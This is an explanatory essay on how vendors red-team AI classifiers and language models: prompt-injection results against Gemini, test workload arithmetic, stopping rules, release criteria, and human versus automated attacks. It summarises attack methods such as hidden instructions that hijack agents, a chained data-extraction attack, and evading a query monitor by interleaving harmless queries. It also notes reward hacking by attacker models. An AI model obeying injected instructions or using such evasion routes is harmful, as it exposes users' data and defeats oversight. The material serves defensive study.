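| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points. But an attacker can choose whichever program works best, and the repair would have made little difference to someone using TAP against the calendar tool.

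Gemini 2.5 had looked much more robust in a test with old attacks. The team had collected 1,799 prompts with hidden texts developed against Gemini 2.0, using tools absent from the training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

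They also say that the training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general abilities, citing its high score on a public leaderboard. The score shows that the model was good, but comparing it with the same model without the extra training would have been better evidence. More capable models weren't automatically safer. Some that were better at following instructions were also easier to attack, presumably because they followed the attacker's instructions better too.

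The strongest results came from combining the training with a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate against the calendar tool was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5, so the warning accounted for most of the reduction. However, it would be hard to use in a real product because it could also stop Gemini from sending a passport number to a hotel at the user's request.

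## How does the cost of testing grow, and when is a product tested enough to ship?

Google's team automated its attacks on Gemini because manual testing couldn't keep up with new versions. A vendor with many products has the same problem on a larger scale, and the workload grows quickly because several factors multiply.

### A year of testing by hand

Suppose a company has 20 detectors, releases a new version of each one every month, and knows of 30 kinds of attack. A tester needs two hours to try one kind of attack on one version, including the check that the altered input still does harm. All these figures are invented, but they show how the yearly workload builds up:

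20 detectors × 12 releases × 30 kinds of attack × 2 hours = 14,400 hours

A full-time tester works about 1,800 hours a year, so the company needs eight testers just to repeat attacks it already knows. If the numbers of detectors, releases and kinds of attack all double, it needs 64. Attackers can also combine different kinds of attack. Thirty kinds make 435 possible pairs, and trying every pair on every release would take 208,800 hours a year, or 116 testers.

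Saving tests for reuse removes much of the repetition. A tester tries each kind of attack on each detector once, which takes 1,200 hours, and saves the altered inputs. A computer then replays them on the other 11 releases. Human testing time no longer grows with the number of releases, but a person still has to do the first test for every new detector and every new kind of attack.

A replay also tests only whether the new version catches the old inputs. Someone repeating the attack by hand would notice when a trick stopped working and try to adjust it. If testers therefore spend 20 hours on new attacks against each release, that adds 4,800 hours. If 5% of the 6,600 replays fail and each failure takes an hour to investigate, that adds another 330. The total is now 6,330 hours, or about three and a half testers. That is less than half the original workload, but far more than the 1,200 hours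 it took to create the stored tests.

### Why Microsoft and Google turned to automation

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how two trends together made fully manual testing impractical at Microsoft. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for ordinary security flaws and evasive inputs. Since then it has built many more AI products, and each one needs more kinds of test because newer models accept images and sound and can act through other software.

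Between 2021 and October 2024, the team completed over 80 operations covering more than 100 products, or roughly 20 operations a year. The invented company has 240 releases a year. At Microsoft's pace, its red team could examine each detector about once a year, and 11 out of 12 releases would go out without a new operation. (An operation is a much bigger job than a two-hour test, so the company could probably fit in some smaller checks.)

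Shi and colleagues at Google say that the fast pace of model development and the models' random behaviour make testing harder. They add that writing attacks by hand is slow and may miss many possible attacks.

Products that behave randomly take more work to test because one run proves little. If the 20 products were filters around language models and each test needed ten runs, the year's 7,200 tests would produce 72,000 answers. Someone who spent five minutes judging each answer would need 6,000 hours, even if a computer did everything else. Microsoft's testers did this kind of work on a small scale when they checked an image generator for gender stereotypes. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

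Both teams worked on products built around generative models, so not all of their reasons for automating apply to a malware detector. Most malware detectors don't need repeated runs, but their vendors still have more products and frequent updates to test. Neither team says how many hours its manual testing took, so their accounts don't show how much time automation saved.

### How discovery slows down

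Even a company with plenty of testers has to decide when to stop testing. It can start by looking at how often the testers still find new flaws.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. He applies it to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. The method uses the Good-Turing estimate:

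*U* ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Here *n* is the number of attempts so far, *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and *U* is the chance that the next attempt will show a new kind. A sample with many kinds seen only once probably comes from a population with many rare kinds that haven't turned up yet.

Suppose testers make 400 attempts on a phishing filter and find 11 kinds of flaw, six of them only once. The chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind is about 6/400, or 1.5%, so finding one should take about 67 more attempts, or 33 hours at half an hour each. If they reach 1,200 attempts with only three kinds seen once, the chance falls to 0.25%, and the next new kind should take about 400 more attempts, or 200 hours.

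These estimates are rough when the number of attempts is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) repeats a guarantee that, with 95% probability, an estimate from *n* attempts is off by at most 1/*n* + 2.42√((ln 80)/*n*). For 400 attempts, that is about 26 percentage points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the guarantee covers every possible mix of flaws, but the 1.5% figure is still imprecise.

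Fuzzing produces far more data. Böhme fuzzed an image decoder and counted the different paths that inputs took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had each been taken by only one input, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, that chance had fallen to a tenth, and the expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to 15 minutes. By then, the fuzzer had found an estimated 97.7% of the paths it could reach, and six more days raised this only to 99.7%.

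The program never crashed in that week, but the path counts can still be used to estimate the risk of a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if testing has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. In this example, a new kind of crash would also count as a new path, so the next input is at least as likely to reveal a new path as a new kind of crash.

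#### The rising price of each new flaw

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much more computing it takes to find additional flaws. They used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same flaws twice as fast took twice as many machines. But each additional flaw found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

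A simple calculation shows why. If a random attempt reveals flaw *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after *n* attempts is:

*S*(*n*) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a product has four flaws, which a random attempt reveals with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

| Attempts | Expected number of flaws found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 |
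| 10,000 | 3.6 |

Each additional flaw takes about ten times as many attempts to find as the one before, because the remaining flaws are much rarer. If all flaws were equally easy to find, testers would find most of them at about the same stage.

Böhme and Falk used records from ordinary runs to calculate how long the same work would take with more machines, rather than running the tests on larger groups. They assumed that the machines could share the work perfectly. In practice, coordinating them would take some extra effort, so the true cost is probably higher.

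The result is also encouraging for vendors, because an attacker who uses the same method also needs more computing power to find each new flaw. In an example from the paper, a company increases its fuzzing from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million for a month and fixes the five critical flaws it finds. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on five million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another.

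Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* bases the decision to stop on cost. More fuzzing costs money for machines, staff and repairs, while too little leaves the company to deal with flaws after release. In the phishing example, finding the next new kind of flaw would take about 200 hours, or $20,000 at $100 an hour. The search is worth continuing if finding that flaw before release would save more than $20,000 on average, allowing for the chance that no attacker would ever have found it.

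#### Where the comparison with classifiers may fail

A red team can use these methods to notice when its current approach is producing fewer new ideas, but using them to predict what attackers will find would be risky.

The estimates cover only the inputs that the tester's method can produce. Böhme compares this to a fishing net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If a red team never tries to hide content in images, a low estimate gives no information about that attack. This limit matters a great deal for classifiers. McFadden and colleagues found that hardened detectors failed badly once the attacker could make new kinds of changes.

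The method also assumes that the tester's strategy stays the same, but a good human tester changes strategy whenever something works. Even a fuzzer can change its strategy enough to make the forecast wrong. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the share of program statements reached would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3% because the fuzzer had adapted its search.

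Someone also has to decide what counts as a new kind of flaw. In fuzzing, software identifies the path each input takes through the code. A neural network usually performs the same calculations on every input, so its code paths do little to distinguish one flaw from another, and people have to sort the findings. If a tester uses one trick to get 70 pages past a filter in 320 attempts, the team will estimate the chance of finding a new kind of flaw at zero if it counts the trick as one kind, or at 22% if it counts each page as a separate kind.

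Retraining is probably the biggest difference. It can change a classifier's answers everywhere, so a flaw that was very rare in the last version may be common in the next. Counts from the old version are then a poor guide to the new one.

### What does it mean if testers find nothing?

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and all fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is no higher than about 1%.

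Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* attempts with no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to tests of AI models. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 attempts, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. At half an hour per attempt, the larger test would take one person 150,000 hours.

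Even a limit of 1% may not be very reassuring, since an attacker who can try hundreds of times is likely to get through at that rate.

The 300 attempts also have to be independent. If they consist of 30 ideas with ten slight variations each, and the variations of an idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made about 30 attempts, and the upper limit is about 9.5%.

#### One success can matter more than 500 failures

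Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose attacks succeed either 1% or 0.5% of the time. If 520 attempts all fail, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. But if the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same 520 failures shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3. A test large enough for a common problem can therefore be nearly useless for a rare one.

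Kaur correctly notes that in the first case, 520 failures are stronger evidence than a single success would be. This is easy to misread, because one success in 520 attempts would also favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, the observer would expect about five successes, so seeing only one would be reassuring to someone estimating an average rate.

A security team has to consider that an attacker can send the one input that works to every customer. Kaur accepts that a reproduced failure proves the system can fail, but that no feasible number of clean results can rule out failure.

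#### Opponents who learn

The rule of three treats an attack as a random draw from the same pool as the red team's attempts. Real attackers learn from each try, and some know tricks the red team hasn't thought of, so their success rate could be far above 1% even if the red team's calculation is correct.

Testers can deal with this by counting whole campaigns, each with many attempts by people who adapt as they go. In Kaur's invented example, a team succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If this team fails, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 failed prompts from a fixed list for a problem that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But a high success rate doesn't by itself make a red team's failure convincing. If the team beats 90% of weak systems but also 85% of strong ones, its failure lowers the odds by a factor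 of only 1.5.

Those percentages are hard to determine. A vendor can measure how often its testers beat old versions with known weaknesses, but it has no sure way to measure how often they beat strong systems, because it can't be certain that any system is strong. The results may also depend on which testers are available. For example, outside experts broke an Anthropic system that had withstood the company's rewards programme.

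### Choosing a release criterion

A vendor could use any of several rules to decide whether a product is ready, and each can fail in a different way.

#### No known severe bypass

The simplest rule is to release the product when nobody knows of a severe way to bypass it. This is a sensible minimum, but a company can meet it by hardly testing at all. The rule should therefore specify how much new testing the release version needs and what skills and access the testers must have. It also works only if the company rates severity honestly.

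#### A cap on the attack success rate

A company might instead require the attack success rate to stay below, say, 5%. This gives engineers a clear target, but the number means little unless the test conditions are stated. As with RAMPART's pass marks, one condition is how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the product meets the cap, but an attacker who gets 50 independent tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

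In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of attack success rates go wrong in this way. They say two rates are comparable when both accurately measure the same thing. The attackers need comparable goals and resources and the same number of tries, and the judge needs to apply the intended definition of success. If a company switches to a more lenient judge between versions, the success rate can change even if the product's security hasn't.

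An average can also hide how the failures are distributed. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the setting that controls a language model's randomness, the average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts changed a great deal. For example, two filters could each be attacked with 100 harmful prompts and miss an average of 10% on a single try. One might always miss the same ten prompts and block the rest, while the other misses each prompt one time in ten. An attacker who tries each prompt 20 times would get ten past the first filter and about 88 past the second.

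#### A minimum cost to the attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest making an attack cost more, ideally much more, than the attacker could gain from it. They recommend repeating red teaming and repair until a system withstands a wide range of attacks, an approach Microsoft used for its Phi-3 language models. They don't set a numerical threshold for sufficient robustness.

This rule comes closest to how a criminal would think, but a vendor can only guess at the attacker's gain. A bypass that takes 30 hours to find costs $3,000 at $100 an hour. That may be too much for someone who wants to send a single phishing message, but it is cheap for a group that can use the same bypass on 100,000 people. The cost can also drop suddenly if somebody publishes the method or builds a tool that automates it.

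Besides hours and money, an attack usually takes many queries to the model, and Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that defenders can look for this activity. They attacked an image classifier 100 times with a black-box method, and every attack eventually succeeded. Adversarial training raised the average number of queries only from 63 to 72, which could be due to chance. The researchers then added a monitor that compared new queries with the 50 before them. It caught 87 of the 100 attacks on the adversarially trained model before they succeeded.

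The researchers also tested whether an attacker could get past the monitor by hiding the suspicious queries among harmless ones. With enough harmless queries in between, nearly every attack succeeded, though each was slower and more expensive. The researchers assumed a single user, but a real attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. The monitor also can't detect an attacker who is practising on a private copy of the product.

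#### Testing the whole product

Eykholt and colleagues complain that researchers usually test a model as if nothing else protected it. Testing the complete product shows which attacks the other layers stop, and it can reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss. In one case they describe, researchers found that the email security company Proofpoint put its spam model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. The researchers sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a substitute model and used it to design messages that evaded the real one. Removing the scores from the headers would have made this attack much harder without any change to the model.

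Microsoft's red team found a similar flaw in a product that processed videos with generative AI. The flaw was in an outdated video component, not the AI model, and it let an attacker use a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems.

In their published tests of Gemini, Shi and colleagues at Google made the opposite choice. They attacked the model without the product's other protections and assumed that the attacker faced no monitoring or query limits. This is a good way to test whether the model itself is improving, since strong protections around it could otherwise hide its weaknesses. But customers use the whole product, so the decision to release should depend mainly on how well the whole product resists attack.

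#### Combining the rules

A company doesn't have to choose only one of these rules. For the phishing filter with the hidden-text flaw, it might release a new version when all of the following are true:

- The complete product has no open finding that both teams rate as severe.
- The filter passes every stored test, including the tests on harmless pages, at the threshold that customers will use.
- Two testers who didn't work on the repair each spend 40 hours on new attacks against this version, seeing only its verdicts, and find no severe bypass.
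- In 300 varied attempts, with the same judge and the same number of tries as last time, no more than three succeed.
- When the testers make repeated attempts from one account, the monitoring system raises an alarm before they get a page through.

These numbers are again only an illustration. With three successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be about 2.6%. A bank might also want a stricter limit than a company that filters advertising. The two teams should agree on the numbers before testing starts, because they may be tempted to accept a fourth success when the release is due.

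## Which work should people do, and which should programs do?

Most writers on red teaming recommend a mixture of people and programs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), for instance, favours automation that people oversee. That advice doesn't tell a red team which jobs to automate. Suppose a tester has found that hidden text misleads a phishing filter. A program could then help in four ways:

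- It could replay every stored attack on each new version and report which ones get through.
- It could produce variants of the tester's finding, such as 500 pages that hide different text in different places.
- It could search for new attacks, using the filter's scores to choose what to try next.
- It could sort the results, so that people read only the attempts that seem to have worked.

Replaying attacks by hand takes many hours and teaches testers little, so it is the easiest job to automate. Searching and sorting are harder to automate because the program needs a way to judge what counts as a success.

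### From Counterfit to PyRIT

Microsoft's red team began by automating the replay of known attacks. It gradually turned its attack scripts for individual AI models into a general tool, Counterfit, which the company released free in 2021. Counterfit runs published attack algorithms against models that take text, images or other inputs. Microsoft said that its testers routinely used the tool to replay known techniques against its live AI services, and that it was piloting Counterfit during development to catch flaws before release. Regular scans also gave teams a baseline for judging later repairs.

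Counterfit did not suit the next generation of products. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, the red team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, recalls that the team got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and found that its existing tools and processes "did not work". The testers had to rethink who might attack such a model and what damage they could do.

They wrote new scripts, which grew into PyRIT, the framework the RAMPART tests are built on. Microsoft (2024) released it as a free tool in February 2024. PyRIT can help with all four jobs. It comes with stored prompts, converters that rewrite or encode a prompt, automated attack strategies such as the Tree of Attacks method that Google used on Gemini, and scorers that evaluate the answers. Vumetric's *PyRIT* (2024) describes an exercise in which Microsoft's testers chose a category of harm, generated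 several thousand malicious prompts for a Copilot product and had PyRIT score the results. But Microsoft warned against using the tool as a substitute for manual red teaming.

It is hard to tell how much PyRIT improved the team's results. *PyRIT* (2024) reports more than 100 operations with the tool, but Bullwinkel and colleagues count fewer operations for the team in total, so the figure may be a count of products instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the tool helped them find serious flaws faster, but they don't compare the number of flaws found with and without it.

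Microsoft has kept developing PyRIT. It built the tool into a testing service for customers of its Foundry platform (Microsoft, 2025), and Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to July 2026. But PyRIT doesn't decide which tests a product needs or which results should stop a release. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, by a Microsoft engineer (vsriramdas, 2026), calls it "a toolkit" and explains how to build a scanner around it that can block a release.

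### Where Microsoft still relies on people

People are useful before a test begins because they understand what the product can do and what it is for. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a small language model that can't read encoded text. A tester who knew this would skip encoded attacks, while a program would waste attempts on them. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a failure could do far more harm.

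People can also combine several weaknesses into one attack. In one Microsoft operation, testers who wrote their prompts by hand first used a less common language to learn about a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the product write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data. A program that only varied a single prompt would have had little chance of finding this attack, because each step built on the one before.

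Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judging test results could reliably spot simple problems such as hate speech, but were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and dangerous weapons. The team brought in specialists to assess answers that neither its testers nor a model could. It also needed people who understood different languages and cultures, and people who could judge how a chatbot's reply might affect a user in distress.

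Some of these lessons matter less for detectors. A sandbox can often confirm that altered malware behaves as before, and reading its log takes no emotional intelligence. But a person may have to decide whether a reworded phishing message would still fool an employee, or whether a phrase sent to a content filter is a threat or a joke, which can depend on where its author lives. The team's experience also comes from tests up to October 2024, and newer language models may be better judges.

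### Manual and automated attempts at the same challenges

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks using data from Crucible, a website where anyone can practise attacking language models. They work for Dreadnode, which runs the site. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. In a typical challenge, the user tries to make a chatbot reveal a secret, and the site can automatically confirm a correct solution.

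They counted each combination of a user and a challenge as one case and checked whether the user eventually solved it:

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Both manual and automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

Together, the cases with any automation had a success rate of 69.5%. When manual attempts did succeed, they were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes. (Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, but the two medians give a ratio of about 7.7.)

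The difference in success rates probably doesn't come from automation alone. Users chose their own approach, and someone who writes an attack program is likely to be more skilled and determined than a casual visitor. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. A visitor who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure, and 41.1% of users never solved any challenge.

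Another bias works the other way and could hide some of the programs' advantage. As Mulla and colleagues point out, people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so programs faced more of the difficult ones. This also helps explain why manual solutions were faster.

The labels are also uncertain. The researchers treated sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models to judge less obvious cases. They acknowledge that this probably mislabelled some manual sessions. The times for individual challenges may also be unreliable. For one challenge, the text gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table lists no manual solutions.

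Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs explore its variations. This may be good advice, but their figures don't directly support it, since users who combined manual and automated work did worse than those who only automated. Perhaps many of them turned to a program after failing by hand. Testing the recommendation would require randomly assigning testers of similar skill to work by hand, with programs, or with both.

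One program got a chatbot to reveal a protected database table on its 614th attempt, and few people would have continued after 613 failures. On another challenge, a person succeeded in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a game.

### People and programs against the same defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, using several kinds of program and a contest with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

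The researchers directly compared the contestants with one of the programs on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. In each, an AI agent had an ordinary office task, and the attacker tried to hijack the agent by hiding instructions in the material it would read. The program kept a pool of candidate texts. It used a language model to improve some of them, tested the new versions on the target, used a second model to score the results from 1 to 10, and repeated this for up to 800 queries.

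At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%). But hundreds of people working separately had many chances to find a good idea, while the program had only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say its results varied a lot between runs, so restarting it several times would probably have helped.

Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the other two did worse than it. These individual results matter more to a company that can hire three testers but can't invite 500, although three people are a very small sample. The contestants also put different amounts of effort into different scenarios.

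The program also had more information than the contestants, which makes the people's success more impressive. When it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, while contestants weren't told whether a defence was in place. People also did better in an earlier comparison, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), but they could use several messages while the programs could send only one.

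Four of the 12 defences were filters that checked text for hidden instructions. The table shows how well they worked when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The stored attack is a fixed text that came with the test scenarios.

| Filter | Stored attack succeeded | Search program succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
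| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

The PIGuard filter made the search program less successful, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. A team that only replayed the stored attack would have concluded that PIGuard stopped every attack.

### Do these results apply to malware and phishing detectors?

People's advantage over programs depends on the kind of classifier. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms broke defended image classifiers far more effectively than any person could, because a program can calculate exactly how to adjust each pixel. With language models, people did better, since small changes in wording have unpredictable effects and existing programs were slow and expensive. Results were similarly split in the evasion contests described earlier, where algorithms won the face-recognition track,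 but for malware, simple tricks worked better than using gradients to build the files.

Each attempt also takes longer with malware. Crucible can check an answer instantly, but checking that an altered file still works can take minutes, so a program that tries thousands of versions loses some of its advantage.

Almost anyone can rewrite a sentence, so a public contest against a chatbot can attract hundreds of useful testers, but far fewer people can alter a Windows program without breaking it. In the 2020 malware contest, only five people got a working file past any model. A vendor of malware detectors therefore can't assume that a crowd would find what its automated testing had missed.

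Phishing falls in between. People can easily rewrite a message, and a program can compare screenshots, but neither step shows whether a victim would still be fooled. The exact success rates from tests on language models are a poor guide for any of these detectors. The division between inventing a trick and repeating it is more likely to apply to them, because Kaspersky's phishing team found its winning trick by hand and then had to repeat it on many pages.

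Security vendors have published little evidence of how they divide the work between people and programs when testing their own detectors. Abnormal AI's *We Attack Our Own Models First* (2026) says that the email security company's engineers spend weeks trying to defeat a detection model before it ships, including by generating variants that score just under the threshold. The company gives no figures to support this claim about itself and doesn't mention language-model agents. CrowdStrike's SafeMind uses such agents, but to test a network's defences rather than a malware or phishing classifier.

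### Training one model for many kinds of attack

Most learned attackers pursue a single goal, such as getting a file past a detector. In April 2026, a group at NVIDIA tried to train a language model that could attack other language models in pursuit of any goal a tester described in words. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, started with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and trained it as follows:

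1. The researchers describe a goal, such as making the target write malware.
2. A larger language model writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for recognising success.
3. The attacking model receives an example and a disguise and writes an attack.
4. The target answers, and another model judges the answer against the rubric.
5. The attacking model receives a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for an attack in the wrong format.

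The training method compares several attacks written from the same instructions. If four attacks get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −0.2, the average is 0.2, so training makes the first attack more likely and the other three less likely. If all four fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so very difficult goals are hard to learn.

The model succeeded 85% of the time on goals from its training, compared with 33.89% for the untrained version. On goals the researchers had held back, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the untrained version. Another version reached 37.8% on the held-back goals, but 29.35% is the fairer estimate because the researchers had selected the first version using separate validation data.

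The 85% and 29.35% figures aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged the first set of attacks and simpler programs checked the second. It is fairer to compare the trained model with the untrained one on the same test. Training added about 8 percentage points on unseen goals and 51 on familiar ones, so most of what the model learned seems to have helped with goals like those it had practised.

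For some of the unseen goals, both models scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal while writing the instructions. As a result, the checking program tested for a different goal from the one the attacking model was given. A person who read the instructions first could have caught this.

Padmakumar and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether the model helps human testers explore more of a target's behaviour and whether its attacks are useful for training defences. They tested it only on language models. A vendor couldn't use it on a malware detector without giving it some way to produce and check working files.

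### A possible division for a phishing filter

A red team that has to test a new version of a phishing filter could organise the work like this:

1. Overnight, a program replays the stored attacks. An engineer investigates only the failures.
2. Two testers look for new tricks by hand. They know how the filter works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, but they don't see the search program's results yet, so that its ideas don't limit theirs.
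3. When a tester finds a trick, a program tries it on many other pages and with small variations. The team learns how general the weakness is, and the engineers get examples for the repair.
4. A search program attacks the filter with every kind of change on the team's list. The testers add their new tricks to that list, since the program can't combine changes that nobody has given it.
5. Programs remove the pages that no longer work. People read a sample of what remains and group the pages by the weakness they exploit.
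6. After the repair, both the testers and the search program attack the new version.

The team should keep the second step even if the program finds more flaws, because a team can overfit its product to automated tests, as Anthropic warns. For a malware detector, the search program could do a larger share of the work if the team has a reliable sandbox. A content filter that covers many languages would need more people.

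### Objections to automated attackers

#### Programs find only what their scorer rewards

A search program improves whatever its scorer measures, even if that differs from what the team wants. Researchers call this reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw it in an attack meant to make a model print a chosen phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times in its prompt, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This earned high scores but showed little about the defence. Padmakumar and colleagues had more trouble with reward hacking in early experiments than in their final system. The early experiments trained a model on one goal with one fixed checking program, while the final system used many goals and rubrics.

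A team can reduce the problem by having people read the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did. It should also check a sample of what the scorer rejected. Suppose 1,500 altered phishing pages get past a filter, and the scorer decides that only 300 of them still work. A tester reads those 300, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 1,200. If five of the 100 turn out to work, the scorer has probably rejected about 60 working pages. At three minutes a page, the tester still spends 20 hours reading, compared with 75 hours for all 1,500 pages.

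An automated search won't target harms that nobody has thought to define. If its scorer checks only for stolen passwords, nothing will steer the search toward pages that trick people into approving a payment. A person has to notice that gap and change the scorer.

#### They repeat one trick

A program that finds a successful attack may produce hundreds of near copies of it. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from trained models were, on average, slightly less diverse than those from the untrained model. When they added a reward for diversity, some versions improved, but training became less stable and some runs collapsed.

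Nasr and colleagues' search program sorted candidates by properties such as length and kept the best one in each group, so a single successful style couldn't fill the whole pool. This preserves some variety, but two texts of very different lengths can still use the same trick. People also produce findings that look different but use the same trick, so grouping findings by cause matters whether people or programs produced them.

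#### Criminals can use the tools too

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that PyRIT can use powerful models without safeguards to jailbreak a model automatically. Padmakumar and colleagues say their methods could also be misused. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping such research secret would be more dangerous, because companies would continue releasing defences that only seem to work.

That is a good argument for publishing test methods, but vendors needn't publish working attacks on products they haven't repaired. A vendor can keep its evasive files and the attack programs it has trained private, limit who can use them and log their use. Criminals may also need these tools less than researchers do. Siva Kumar reports that when Microsoft's team searched online forums for jailbreaks, it found popular handwritten prompts but none of the strings of characters that attack algorithms produce.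 But his account predates the most recent tools, and better programs could make automated attacks more attractive.

#### Testers may lose their skill

If programs do most of the attacking, testers may get too little practice to notice what the programs miss. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, compare automated red teaming with content moderation. Social networks automated much of their moderation to handle more posts at lower cost. Moderators then had to work faster without better support, and the automatic systems could add to their work by flagging harmless posts.

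Zhang and colleagues want red teams to use automation that makes people better at the work, such as training material that gradually gets harder and programs that vary an expert's prompts. A program could also alter disturbing images so that testers can judge them with less distress. Zhang and colleagues argue by analogy and didn't measure whether red teamers lose skill.

A company could test whether its staff are losing their skill at manual attacks. Twice a year, testers could attack an old version of the product by hand, without being told about its known flaws, while the company records how many flaws they find and how long they take. If the results get worse, the testers probably need more time for attacks of their own.
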